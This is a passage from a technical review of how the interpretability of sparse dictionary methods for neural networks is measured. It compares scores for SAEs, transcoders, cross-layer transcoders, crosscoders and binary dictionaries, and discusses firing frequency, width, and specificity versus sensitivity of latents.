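The sensitivity tests excluded even more latents. Tian and colleagues kept only latents that fired on at least 15 passages in 2 million tokens and still fired when they cut those passages to about 20 tokens. These conditions removed 51% of latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of 1 million. The reported average for the widest dictionaries therefore covers only about a fifth of their latents, probably those with simpler and more common patterns.

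### Latents that fire very often

If rarity helps a latent's score, latents that fire very often should score badly, and there is some evidence of this from Boltz-1. Jedryszek and Crook first compared groups of latents that mostly fired often, and report that almost none were clearly interpretable. They then sampled 150 latents that fired less often, between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency. Of the 141 that passed their screening, 17 (12%) met the standard of finding the intruder in at least half of the trials, and 61 met the looser standard of accuracy significantly better than guessing.

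The researchers give no pass rate for the frequent latents, so the size of the difference is unknown. They were also testing whether latents that reappear in independently trained dictionaries are easier to interpret, not measuring the effect of frequency, and they chose the lower frequency band after their first comparison failed to answer that question.

Frequent latents may also score badly for a reason unrelated to their meaning. The more often a latent fires, the more likely it is to fire on the intruder too, which makes the intruder a poor one. In the lower band this happened in 6% of trials and made no clear difference to accuracy. But those trials were concentrated in the most active latents, one of which fired on the intruder in 22 of 24 trials, so the problem could have been much more common in the high-frequency group.

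The Boltz-1 dictionary is also unusually dense. At any one time, 256 of its 2,048 latents are active, so the average latent is active 12.5% of the time, about 300 times the average for latents in Gemma's wider dictionaries. Even Boltz-1's "low-frequency" latents may fire often by language-model standards, so the low pass rate is weak evidence about typical language-model latents.

How frequent firing affects a latent's score also depends on the test. The dense GPT-2 dictionary that Gao and colleagues tested scored well because simple word patterns often correctly predict when a latent fires if it fires almost everywhere. In an intruder test, such latents give the judge very little basis for telling the intruder from the other examples. Karvonen and colleagues list uninterpretable high-frequency latents among the problems that researchers can miss when they judge dictionaries only by sparsity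 and reconstruction.

### Width and human concepts in image models

Another way to test dictionaries is to look for latents that match concepts people have already labelled. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained four dictionary designs, with widths from 128 to 4,096, on two sets of photographs. One set shows birds, labelled for features such as colour and pattern, and the other shows everyday scenes, labelled for the objects in them.

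For each label, the researchers searched for up to three latents that together were active on the photographs with that label, and measured the match with the F1 score. Even dictionaries with random weights matched the labels better when they were wider, because there were more latents to choose from. The researchers therefore subtracted the score of a random dictionary of the same width.

The remaining CLIP results were mixed. On the bird photographs, two of the designs matched best at widths of 256 and 512 and then got worse, while the other two kept improving up to 2,048 or 4,096. On the everyday scenes, matches generally improved with width and then levelled off.

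Next, the researchers tested whether the matched latents tracked the labelled feature. They used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as a bird's breast changing from plain to spotted, or an umbrella disappearing from a street. The matched latents should switch on when the feature appears and off when it disappears. Because everything else in the picture stays the same, a latent that responds only to the general scene would fail the test. In this way, the test resembles scoring the Boston latent against passages about other cities.

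Wider dictionaries often did worse on this test. On the bird photographs, the TopK design's matches kept improving up to a width of 2,048, but its response to edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, three of the four designs responded less well to edited pictures at the largest widths, even though their matches to the labels held steady or improved. The fourth, Matryoshka, did best at 2,048 and then levelled off, but its scores were lower overall. Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate widths give the best balance.

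The widest dictionary in this study is about as wide as the narrowest in SAEBench, so the best widths for image models can't be applied to language models. The two studies also measure different things. If a wide dictionary splits a broad concept into dozens of specialised latents, no three of them will match the broad label well, even if each is easy to explain. For example, a latent for Boston could have a short, accurate explanation but miss nearly every other city.

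## Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders compared

Two dictionaries with the same width and L0 can differ in what they read from the model and what they predict. An SAE reconstructs the vector it reads, while a transcoder reads an MLP block's input and predicts the block's output. In tests on four small models, transcoder latents scored 4 to 15 percentage points higher than SAE latents on fuzzing, but a blind test with human raters found almost no difference. Few scores of any kind exist for dictionaries that cover several layers or several models at once.

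### Transcoders and skip transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the transcoder as

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where $x$ is the input to the MLP block. These are the equations of an SAE with one change: the target is $\text{MLP}(x)$ instead of $x$. A trained transcoder can therefore stand in for the block, with a few active latents doing the work of thousands of neurons.

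The purpose was to trace how latents in one layer influence latents in a later one. With SAEs, the path between two latents can run through every neuron of a block, and the strength of the connection changes with the text. With transcoders, the direct contribution of an earlier latent $i$ to a later latent $j$ is

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ writes and $e_j$ is the direction that latent $j$ reads. Only $z_i$ depends on the text. The other factor is fixed once training ends, so researchers can study it without running the model. They can do the same with the model's input tokens. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the tokens with the strongest direct input included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of mostly Polish surnames.

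Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear shortcut from input to output and called the result a skip transcoder:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ can handle the nearly linear part of what an MLP block does, which leaves the latents free for the rest. However, $W_{\text{skip}}$ has no latents, so its contribution to the output has no explanation, and this doesn't lower the dictionary's explanation scores.

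### Scores in five settings

Paulo and colleagues trained all three types on Pythia 160M, and SAEs and skip transcoders on three larger models. Their SAEs read and reconstruct MLP outputs. They trained every dictionary with TopK on 8 billion tokens and compared the types at the same width and L0.

The scoring followed the earlier study of Gemma 2 9B, with Llama 3.1 70B as explainer and scorer, but used 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages per latent instead of 100 of each. Fuzzing and detection covered about 500 latents from each dictionary, but simulation covered only 50. The last column of the table shows how much the model's prediction loss rises when the dictionary's output replaces the real MLP output. A dash marks a missing result.

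| Model, width and active latents | Dictionary | Fuzzing (%) | Detection (%) | Simulation | Loss increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, 32,768, 32 active | SAE | 74.6 | 70.2 | 0.28 | 1.10 |
| Pythia 160M, 32,768, 32 active | Transcoder | 85.4 | 78.7 | 0.46 | 1.23 |
| Pythia 160M, 32,768, 32 active | Skip transcoder | 86.4 | 80.9 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 160M, 32,768, 64 active | SAE | 71.8 | 67.2 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
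| Pythia 160M, 32,768, 64 active | Transcoder | 83.7 | 77.5 | – | 1.46 |
| Pythia 160M, 32,768, 64 active | Skip transcoder | 86.9 | 81.1 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Pythia 410M, 65,536, 32 active | SAE | 78.4 | 72.7 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Pythia 410M, 65,536, 32 active | Skip transcoder | 89.5 | 83.8 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 131,072, 32 active | SAE | 77.2 | 71.7 | 0.34 | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 131,072, 32 active | Skip transcoder | 85.7 | 79.4 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
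| Gemma 2 2B, 131,072, 32 active | SAE | 80.5 | 75.8 | 0.35 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 131,072, 32 active | Skip transcoder | 84.6 | 79.6 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

The skip transcoder beat the SAE on every test in every setting. On Pythia 160M with 32 active latents, it led by 11.8 points on fuzzing, not far below the 14-point gap between latents and the top 32 neurons in Gemma 2 9B. The smaller gap of 4.1 points on Gemma 2 2B is still too large to be explained by the choice of 500 latents. Transcoder latents' scores also varied less than those of SAE latents, and their explanations produced fewer false positives.

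The plain transcoder's advantage is less clear. Its latents scored far higher than the SAE's on Pythia 160M, but it raised the model's loss more in both settings. Doubling the number of active latents should have reduced this loss increase, as it did for the other two types, but instead the increase grew. One of those runs may have trained badly.

Pythia 160M is also the only model on which the study scored transcoders both with and without the skip connection. The claim that the connection doesn't make latents harder to explain therefore depends on one small model.

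Later work cast some doubt on the benefits of the skip connection. A joint report from five organisations, by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others, found that skip transcoders for GPT-2 had lower reconstruction error than ordinary ones but no clear improvement in replacement score. This score measures the share of influence on the model's output that researchers can trace through latents rather than unexplained error. Shabalin and Paulo, who co-wrote the paper that introduced skip transcoders, worked on that part of the report.

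### Why the gap shrinks

The fuzzing gap is 15.1 points at its largest and 4.1 in Gemma 2 2B. Model size does not clearly explain the difference, because Pythia 410M's gap of 11.1 points is almost the same as Pythia 160M's with equally many active latents. Llama and Gemma also differ from the Pythia models in having gated MLP blocks, and their dictionaries were wider and trained on different text.

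Average firing frequency (active latents divided by width) fits the pattern better.

| Setting | Average firing frequency | Fuzzing gap, skip transcoder minus SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, 64 active | 0.20% | 15.1 points |
| Pythia 160M, 32 active | 0.10% | 11.8 points |
| Pythia 410M | 0.05% | 11.1 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.02% | 8.5 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.02% | 4.1 points |

The gap is smaller when latents are rarer, possibly because SAE scores benefit more from rarity. When the number of active latents on Pythia 160M fell from 64 to 32, the SAE gained 2.8 points and the skip transcoder lost 0.5. But the five settings differ in too many ways to establish the cause, and Llama's gap is twice Gemma's at the same frequency.

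Differences in how often latents fire might also explain part of the transcoders' advantage. Dictionaries with the same width and L0 have the same average firing frequency, but the frequencies of their individual latents can be distributed differently. Paulo and colleagues show plots in which transcoders have fewer very frequent latents and more very rare ones than SAEs, although they don't consider the differences significant. A random transcoder latent may therefore fire less often than a random SAE latent, and the test is easier for rare latents when the non-activating passages are random.

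The simulation scores are the best evidence against this objection. The researchers computed them only on activating passages, so an explanation gained nothing from easy non-activating text. The skip transcoders still led by 0.09 to 0.19. With 50 latents per dictionary, the smaller differences could be chance in any one model, but the same type is unlikely to lead five times by chance.

### Reading the input or the output

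In this study, sparse autoencoders and transcoders both predict the MLP block's output, but the autoencoders read that output while the transcoders read the block's input. A latent's activations depend entirely on what its encoder reads, so the scores compare latents that read different vectors. They don't show that predicting the block's computation produces better latents than reconstructing its output.

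The input may be easier to describe than the output because it comes from the residual stream, which carries information about the current token and its context. The output is what the block adds to the stream, and some of that may matter mainly for what the model will write next. Fuzzing and detection would give a low score to a latent that tracks such information, even if its effect is clear.

Results from Llama 3.1 8B suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. SAEs on the residual stream scored only 2 points higher on fuzzing than SAEs on MLP outputs. That difference should have been larger if most of the transcoders' advantage came from the choice of which activations to read. This evidence is only indirect, though, because the models and dictionaries were different.

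A year earlier, Dunefsky and colleagues had made the opposite choice and trained their SAE on the MLP input, which the transcoder also read. The two dictionaries differed only in what they predicted. They chose this setup because they planned to judge latents by their activations and wanted both encoders to work in the same space.

They shuffled together 50 random latents from each of the two dictionaries, both trained on layer 15 of Pythia 410M. Without knowing which dictionary each latent came from, they looked at the text that most strongly activated it and recorded whether they saw a pattern.

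| Rating | Transcoder | SAE on MLP inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

The researchers concluded that transcoder latents were about as interpretable as SAE latents, but their sample was so small that the transcoder could be anywhere from about 20 percentage points ahead to about 10 behind.

The comparison favours transcoders more when single-token latents are excluded. Among the interpretable latents, 16 from the SAE and 6 from the transcoder seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context. Excluding them leaves 35 interpretable latents for the transcoder and 22 for the SAE, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic's shuffled-weights control showed that single-token latents, though interpretable, are little evidence of what the model has learned.

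The two studies share a model, Pythia 410M, on which the skip transcoder led the SAE by 11 points. The SAE's input could explain the disagreement, but so could other differences between the studies. People saw only the strongest activations, while Llama 70B judged passages from all ten deciles, and transcoder explanations worsen less than SAE explanations as activations weaken. The earlier dictionaries also used a sparsity penalty instead of TopK. Running an SAE on MLP inputs, an SAE on MLP outputs and a transcoder through the same test would separate the effect of a dictionary's input from the effect of its prediction target, but neither study did this.

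Transcoder latents can also score well in a much larger model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) adds sparse latents to a base model to reproduce the behaviour of its reasoning-trained version, QwQ-32B. Across 3,200 latents, 50 from each of 64 layers, average detection accuracy was about 0.80 on the strongest activations and 0.71 on evenly sampled ones. Raising the L0 from 0.3 to 0.9 changed neither figure by more than 0.004. The test included no SAE, so it doesn't show whether transcoders or SAEs score higher.

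### Cross-layer transcoders

Training a separate transcoder for every layer often produces several latents for one concept, because a concept can persist from layer to layer. A cross-layer transcoder reduces this duplication. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, write this as

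$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell})$$

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{m=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{m \to \ell}\,a^{m}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of the latents that read there, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. The new part is the sum, which lets latents from all earlier layers contribute. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer version collapsed into latents at the first layer. This makes the computation easier to follow, but the model may actually use the longer chain.

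Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders with 300,000 to 10 million latents on an 18-layer model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They scored the latents with the sort eval and a second test from Anthropic's 2024 update, the contrastive eval. In the contrastive eval, a language model writes two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves a chosen concept, such as survivorship bias or the taste of coffee. If a latent is active on just one of the two, Claude reads the examples that activate the latent most strongly and guesses which sentence it is. A random guess would be right half the time. This test is harder for a vague latent than one that uses random passages, because the two sentences are so similar.

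On both tests, cross-layer transcoders scored higher than separate transcoders for each layer, and both scored substantially higher than neurons whose weaker activations the researchers had set to zero. Scores also rose with the number of latents, but the larger dictionaries were trained for more steps, so width alone may not explain the increase. The researchers plot these scores but don't tabulate them, so it is hard to compare the size of the advantage with the results for Pythia, Llama and Gemma.

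With equal numbers of latents, a cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model has about nine times as many decoder parameters as a set of per-layer transcoders, which complicates the comparison. When Ameisen and colleagues matched training compute instead, the cross-layer transcoder did better on some measures and about equally well on others.

High scores didn't prevent mistakes in naming individual latents. For two-digit addition, the researchers could check a latent's activity on all 10,000 possible problems, and they found that they had mislabelled several latents when they relied on ordinary text. For example, they had labelled one as responding to sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They also tried twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no latent that was active on all twelve. Each latent covered only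 some of the contexts, and the latents became more specific as the dictionaries grew.

Very little evidence on explanation scores comes from outside Anthropic. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released open software that trains cross-layer transcoders and writes explanations for their latents. They used it on Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 latents per layer. They measured reconstruction and replacement scores but didn't test the explanations. The joint report from five organisations found that cross-layer transcoders generally had better replacement scores than separate ones, but it didn't compare how well people or models could explain their latents either.

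### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a more general dictionary that can read from several layers as well as write to them. Its basic form is

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,a^{\ell} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big)$$

$$\hat{a}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$$

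where $a^{\ell}$ is now the model's activation vector at layer $\ell$. Each latent in $f$ has a single activation per token, but a separate decoder direction for every layer. If the sum runs over two models instead of several layers, the same equations give latents that the models share and latents that belong mainly to one of them.

A crosscoder latent has one activation per token, so the usual scoring methods work on it without changes. However, Lindsey and colleagues did not systematically assess interpretability. They report only an informal impression that crosscoder latents are about as interpretable as SAE latents.

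In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues used crosscoders to compare two models and found that latents exclusive to one model tend to be more polysemantic and fire more often than shared ones. Researchers looking for differences between models most want to understand these exclusive latents. An average interpretability score for the whole crosscoder would hide the problem if most latents were shared.

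Later studies have used explanation scores mostly to check other results. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) calls a latent interpretable if its detection score is at least 0.8, with Claude 4.1 Opus as the judge. This is a fairly strict standard, since the median SAE latent in Gemma 2 9B scored only 0.74 on its own test. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) trained crosscoders with a penalty on how strongly latents interact inside an MLP block, and found that the penalty did not make explanations of the latents less accurate. That test used only top-activating and non-activating tokens, so it reveals little about weaker activations. Neither result shows whether a crosscoder's latents are easier to explain than those of an SAE with a similar firing frequency.

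### Different kinds of SAE

SAEs also differ in how they limit the number of active latents. The standard ReLU design penalises the total size of the activations, and this makes useful activations too small. Several newer designs avoid this problem. The table describes the seven designs that Karvonen and colleagues trained for SAEBench.

| Design | How it limits or organises the latents |
|---|---|
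| ReLU | Sets negative values to zero and penalises the total size of the rest |
| P-annealing | Starts with the same penalty and moves it closer to a count of active latents during training |
| Gated | Decides separately whether a latent is active and how strongly |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each latent and leaves values above it unchanged |
| TopK | Keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token |
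| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest latents across a batch of tokens, with $k$ per token on average |
| Matryoshka | Nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to reconstruct the activations |

A fair comparison has to hold L0 constant, because explanation scores often rise as L0 falls. TopK designs set L0 directly, but designs that use a sparsity penalty can miss the target. Karvonen and colleagues therefore compared curves across a range of L0 values instead of single dictionaries.

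At an L0 below 100, these curves clearly separate the designs on reconstruction, with BatchTopK best and ReLU worst. Explanation scores separate them much less clearly. Karvonen and colleagues note that automated scoring has often distinguished designs poorly, citing the paper that introduced the Gated SAE as an example. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight SAEBench measures at typical L0 values, but not on automated interpretability. Their main advantage is that they keep a broad concept in one latent, without arbitrary gaps, and a detection test on random text rarely exposes such gaps.

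Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in 2024, using SAEs with about 260,000 latents and Claude 3 Haiku as the judge. At the same reconstruction error, the newer designs scored higher than the standard ReLU design on the sort and contrastive evals. The newer designs scored so similarly that the team warned against drawing strong conclusions from the differences between them.

The advantage over ReLU is less independent of reconstruction quality than it looks. Anthropic tried many interpretability measures and kept three that improved reliably as the training loss of ordinary SAEs fell, so these measures are likely to favour any design with a lower loss. Anthropic chose them this way because, in its experience, a lower loss had gone with better latents, but the result can't then separately confirm that belief.

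Sampling error also limits what these comparisons can detect. If the scores of single latents have a standard deviation of 0.15, roughly what the Gemma 2 9B results imply, then with 1,000 latents per dictionary, as in SAEBench, two designs would need to differ by about 0.013 for the difference to stand out from chance. With 128 latents, they would need to differ by about 0.04. *C²R* (2026), which changes SAE training to reduce feature splitting, used samples of 128 and found no significant effect on interpretability. It could have missed a real change as large as the difference between Gemma 2 2B's SAE and skip transcoder.

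## Explanations at weak and at peak activations

A latent's strongest examples can make it look more interpretable than it is. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes one such latent, from a skip transcoder for the small open model SmolLM2-135M. In its top seven activation deciles, the latent fires inside Python documentation strings, but in the lower deciles it also fires in many kinds of text unrelated to code. Neurons have the same problem, usually to a greater degree.

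### Which examples the explainer reads

Paulo and colleagues tested how much the choice of examples matters, using Gemma 2 9B's dictionaries with 131,000 latents. The explainer wrote from a latent's strongest examples, a random sample of all its activating examples, or a stratified sample with equal numbers from each part of the activation range. They scored all the explanations with their usual test, which covers all ten deciles. The table gives median scores.

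| Examples the explainer read | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Stratified | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The differences are small because two effects partly cancel out. Explanations written from the strongest examples are narrower, which helps the scorer reject non-activating text but makes it miss more activating passages, especially in the weakest deciles. Explanations written from the whole range also work less well on weak activations, but the drop is smaller. Many earlier studies would have missed this difference because they used mainly strong activations both to write explanations and to test them.

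Despite the fuzzing and detection results, explanations from the whole range may not be the best ones for finding a latent's activity in ordinary text. Half of the test passages were non-activating, a far smaller share than in ordinary text. Suppose a scorer using a narrow explanation catches 50% of activating passages and wrongly accepts 4% of the others, while with a broad one it catches 65% and wrongly accepts 13%. On a balanced test the two explanations score 0.73 and 0.76, the same as the fuzzing medians for the strongest and random examples. If the latent fires in 1 passage in 1,000, about 1.2% of the passages flagged with the narrow explanation would actually activate it, compared with 0.5% for the broad one.

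The choice of examples can affect a single latent's scores much more than it affects the medians. Given the strongest examples for one latent in layer 8, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. This explanation scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Given examples from the whole range, the explainer described words for separation, such as "buffers" and "cushions", along with "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". This explanation scored 0.95 and 0.93. The latent may partly be responding to the spelling "buff", which wouldn't be apparent from the strongest examples if they all contained "buffer". The higher-scoring explanation lists unrelated meanings, so a high score across the whole range doesn't prove that a latent is monosemantic.

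The order was reversed for a latent in layer 32. The explanation written from its strongest examples described food and events involving food, often with leftovers, and scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. The explanation written from examples across the whole range of activations described tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. It scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely better than guessing.

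The food explanation scored 0.89 across passages from all ten deciles, so it must also hold for many of the weaker activations. The latent had a clear pattern that the explainer failed to identify from the mixed examples. With only the second explanation, a researcher would probably have called this latent uninterpretable. Writing both explanations and keeping the higher-scoring one would have given the right result for both latents, but it would have required scoring each latent twice.

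In their study of transcoders, Paulo and colleagues found that explanations lost accuracy more slowly toward weak activations for transcoders and skip transcoders than for SAEs. They conclude that transcoder latents probably respond to one concept over more of their activation range, though the difference could also arise because the two types of dictionary take different inputs.

### Specificity from strong to weak

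Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic define a latent's specificity as the likelihood that its concept is present when the latent fires at a given strength. They measured it for four latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, chosen because their meanings seemed straightforward: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations of each latent on the same 0-to-3 scale that the team used to compare latents with neurons.

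The strongest activations all matched their explanations well, and the ratings fell as activations weakened. Some weak activations were still loosely related to the concept. The transit latent, for example, fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

Templeton and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the decline. The model might use a latent's strength to represent its confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is to that concept. The bridge latent fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, which fits the second idea. In both cases the weak activations would be meaningful, and a broader explanation could cover them. But the dictionary might also have separated the concepts badly, or directions that aren't quite perpendicular might interfere with one another. The explanation might also be slightly wrong in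 a way that shows up mainly at low strength. The ratings aren't enough to distinguish between these causes.

The researchers weren't very worried about the weakest activations, because the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most. They had also found that setting weak activations to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* counters that weak activations are far more common than strong ones, so most of the text that activates the bridge latent has nothing to do with the bridge. A reply to the post accepts that removing weak activations harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones, but adds that several weak activations could combine to produce an important behaviour. It suggests measuring how much of a latent's total activation fits its name.

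A simple model shows why that measure is useful. Suppose a latent's activations follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare. With strength $t$ measured in multiples of the mean, the share of activations above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, and their share of the latent's total activation is

$$(1+t)\,e^{-t}$$

Among about 12,000 such activations, the largest is typically around ten times the mean. The table divides the range at the median and at half the maximum.

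| Part of the range | Share of activations | Share of total activation |
|---|---|---|
| Above half the maximum | 0.7% | 4% |
| Between the median and half the maximum | 49% | 81% |
| Below the median | 50% | 15% |

For a latent like this, Templeton and colleagues would be right that the weakest half of the activations contributes little. But an explanation that fits only activations above half the maximum would cover 4% of the total activation. Most of the total comes from the middle of the range, so an explanation most needs testing there. Real latents will have other distributions, and total activation is only a rough guide to a latent's effect on the model.

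### Latents that are only on or off

Quirke and colleagues tried to solve the problem of weak activations by removing differences in strength altogether. Their binary dictionaries add one step to the TopK design:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{Binarise}\big[\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})\big] + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Binarise turns every positive activation into 1 and everything else into 0. A latent can no longer be faintly active, so the dictionary can't store information in small differences in activation strength. This function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the researchers trained with the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead.

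They trained binary and continuous dictionaries on SmolLM2-135M, with 16 to 128 active latents per token and three random starting points for each setting. To score a dictionary, they sampled 100 latents from each of four layers. Llama 3.1 explained each latent from examples across all activation deciles, then judged 50 activating and 50 random non-activating passages. The researchers report F1 scores instead of accuracy.

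When every latent was weighted equally, binary skip transcoders matched or beat continuous ones on fuzzing in every layer and at every sparsity. But they were less faithful to the model, since replacing an MLP block with a binary transcoder raised the model's prediction loss more than replacing it with a continuous one.

The advantage in interpretability disappeared when Quirke and colleagues weighted latents by how often they fire. If latent $i$ has firing frequency $f_i$ and score $F_i$, the weighted average is

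$$\bar{F}_w = \frac{\sum_i f_i F_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

Unlike the ordinary average, which describes a latent picked at random, the weighted average describes an activation picked at random. It is therefore closer to what someone would see when reading through the latents active on a text. By this measure, the binary dictionaries often scored below the continuous ones.

The researchers attribute the drop to latents that fire extremely often. In layer 9, the most frequent binary latent fired on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous latent fired on more than 10%. These frequent latents tended to score badly, and the one Quirke and colleagues print has no visible pattern.

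A few such latents can dominate a weighted average taken over a small sample. Suppose 99 sampled latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens and have an F1 of 0.9, and one fires on 50% of tokens and has an F1 of 0.5. The ordinary average is 0.90, but the weighted average is 0.57. In the full dictionary, that frequent latent would matter much less, because with 32 latents active per token it would account for only 1.6% of the activity. A weighted score based on 100 latents per layer therefore depends heavily on whether the sample includes a very frequent one. The three training runs reduce this problem but don't remove it.

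### Whether polysemanticity can be removed

Quirke and colleagues suspect that the binary dictionaries moved the information once stored in weak activations into very frequent latents. If so, it may be impossible to remove all polysemanticity, because removing it from one place would push it into another. They say they can't prove this, but if they are right, nobody will ever fully break a model's activations down into interpretable parts. They compare this with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that the mind isn't built from logical atoms.

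One of their experiments gives the idea some support. They sorted the latents of a binary transcoder by fuzzing score and divided them into groups with about the same total number of activations. They removed one group at a time and measured how much the model's loss rose. Most groups had nearly the same effect, and only two groups of very interpretable latents had a larger one. So the badly explained latents carry information that the model uses.

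However, the paper's own results for a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, don't fit the pattern. The table gives F1 scores averaged over four layers.

| Test | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, unweighted | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted | 0.702 | 0.670 |

The binary dictionaries still scored higher after weighting, and weighting lowered the continuous fuzzing scores more than the binary ones. These results come from a single training run. The continuous detection score of 0.670 is also barely above the F1 of 0.667 that a scorer would get on a balanced test by always answering "activating". The same 0.670 appears in both rows, which may be a copying error.

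Besides changing the model size, Quirke and colleagues used a different optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) for the larger model's dictionaries than for most of the smaller model's. The very frequent latents may therefore have been partly a side effect of how the researchers trained the smaller model's dictionaries.

Anthropic had already run into a similar problem. Its researchers tried a different sparsity penalty, based on the tanh function, and got many uninterpretable latents that fired very often. In August 2024 Anthropic reported that the problem had gone away, probably because of general improvements in its training method. Its dictionaries with the tanh penalty now had about as many frequent latents as other designs, and these were roughly as interpretable. But the problem isn't always easy to fix, since Quirke and colleagues mention that another group tried penalising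 frequent latents directly and didn't find it very promising.

Binary dictionaries might also need such latents for a simpler reason. Some things a model represents come in degrees, such as how positive a review is. One continuous latent can record the degree, but $m$ on-or-off latents can record at most $2^m$ levels. A binary dictionary would have to spread the quantity over several latents, and some of those might fire often and mean little on their own. This would be a limitation of on-or-off latents, not evidence that the model's activations lack interpretable parts. Quirke and colleagues suggest that future dictionaries could mix binary and continuous latents.

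The paper doesn't directly test whether the frequent binary latents carry the same information as the weak activations of a continuous dictionary. Its results are fair evidence that making latents binary doesn't remove uninterpretable activity in a small model, but only weak evidence that no method could.

### How often a latent fires on text that fits

Sensitivity, the reverse of specificity, is how likely a latent is to fire when its concept is present. Quirke and colleagues examined a binary latent that had perfect fuzzing and detection scores and was explained as the verb "search" and its variants. In the passages that activated it, the latent stayed off for other uses of "search" and similar words. Anthropic often found the same thing with pairs of sentences. For example, a latent for flowers might fire on a description of one kind of flower but not on a description of another.

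In July 2024 Anthropic tried to measure sensitivity on ordinary text for the four latents whose specificity it had rated. For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 passages of 128 tokens and rated how relevant the concept was to each passage, from 0 to 10. Too few passages were about the Golden Gate Bridge to test the latent for that concept. For the other three, the researchers took the passages rated 9 or 10 and counted a latent as active if it fired on any token in the passage.

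Even by this generous standard, the latents didn't fire in most of the passages. The brain science latent didn't fire in a passage Claude had rated 10, about nerve fibres regrowing in the central nervous system. The tourist attraction latent didn't fire in a passage about Angkor Wat.

Other latents in the same dictionaries responded to more of these passages but often fitted the concept less well. For brain science, the most responsive latent seemed to fire on descriptions of experimental methods in studies of people. The best result came from the tourist attraction passages, where a latent for the history of such attractions fired in every passage rated 9 or 10, but not in every lower-rated one.

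These results look much worse than the average sensitivities of 0.85 or more that Tian and colleagues found in *Gemma Scope*'s dictionaries, but the two studies tested different things. Anthropic started from a short name for the latent and looked for text that fitted it, so a latent could fail just because its name was too broad. Tian and colleagues generated text directly from the latent's own examples. Adding a written description to their prompt made the new text less likely to activate the latent, apparently because many descriptions were too general. Overly broad names therefore probably account for much of the failure in Anthropic's test. In an informal check, the bridge latent, which has a narrower name, was the most active latent on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in each of several languages.

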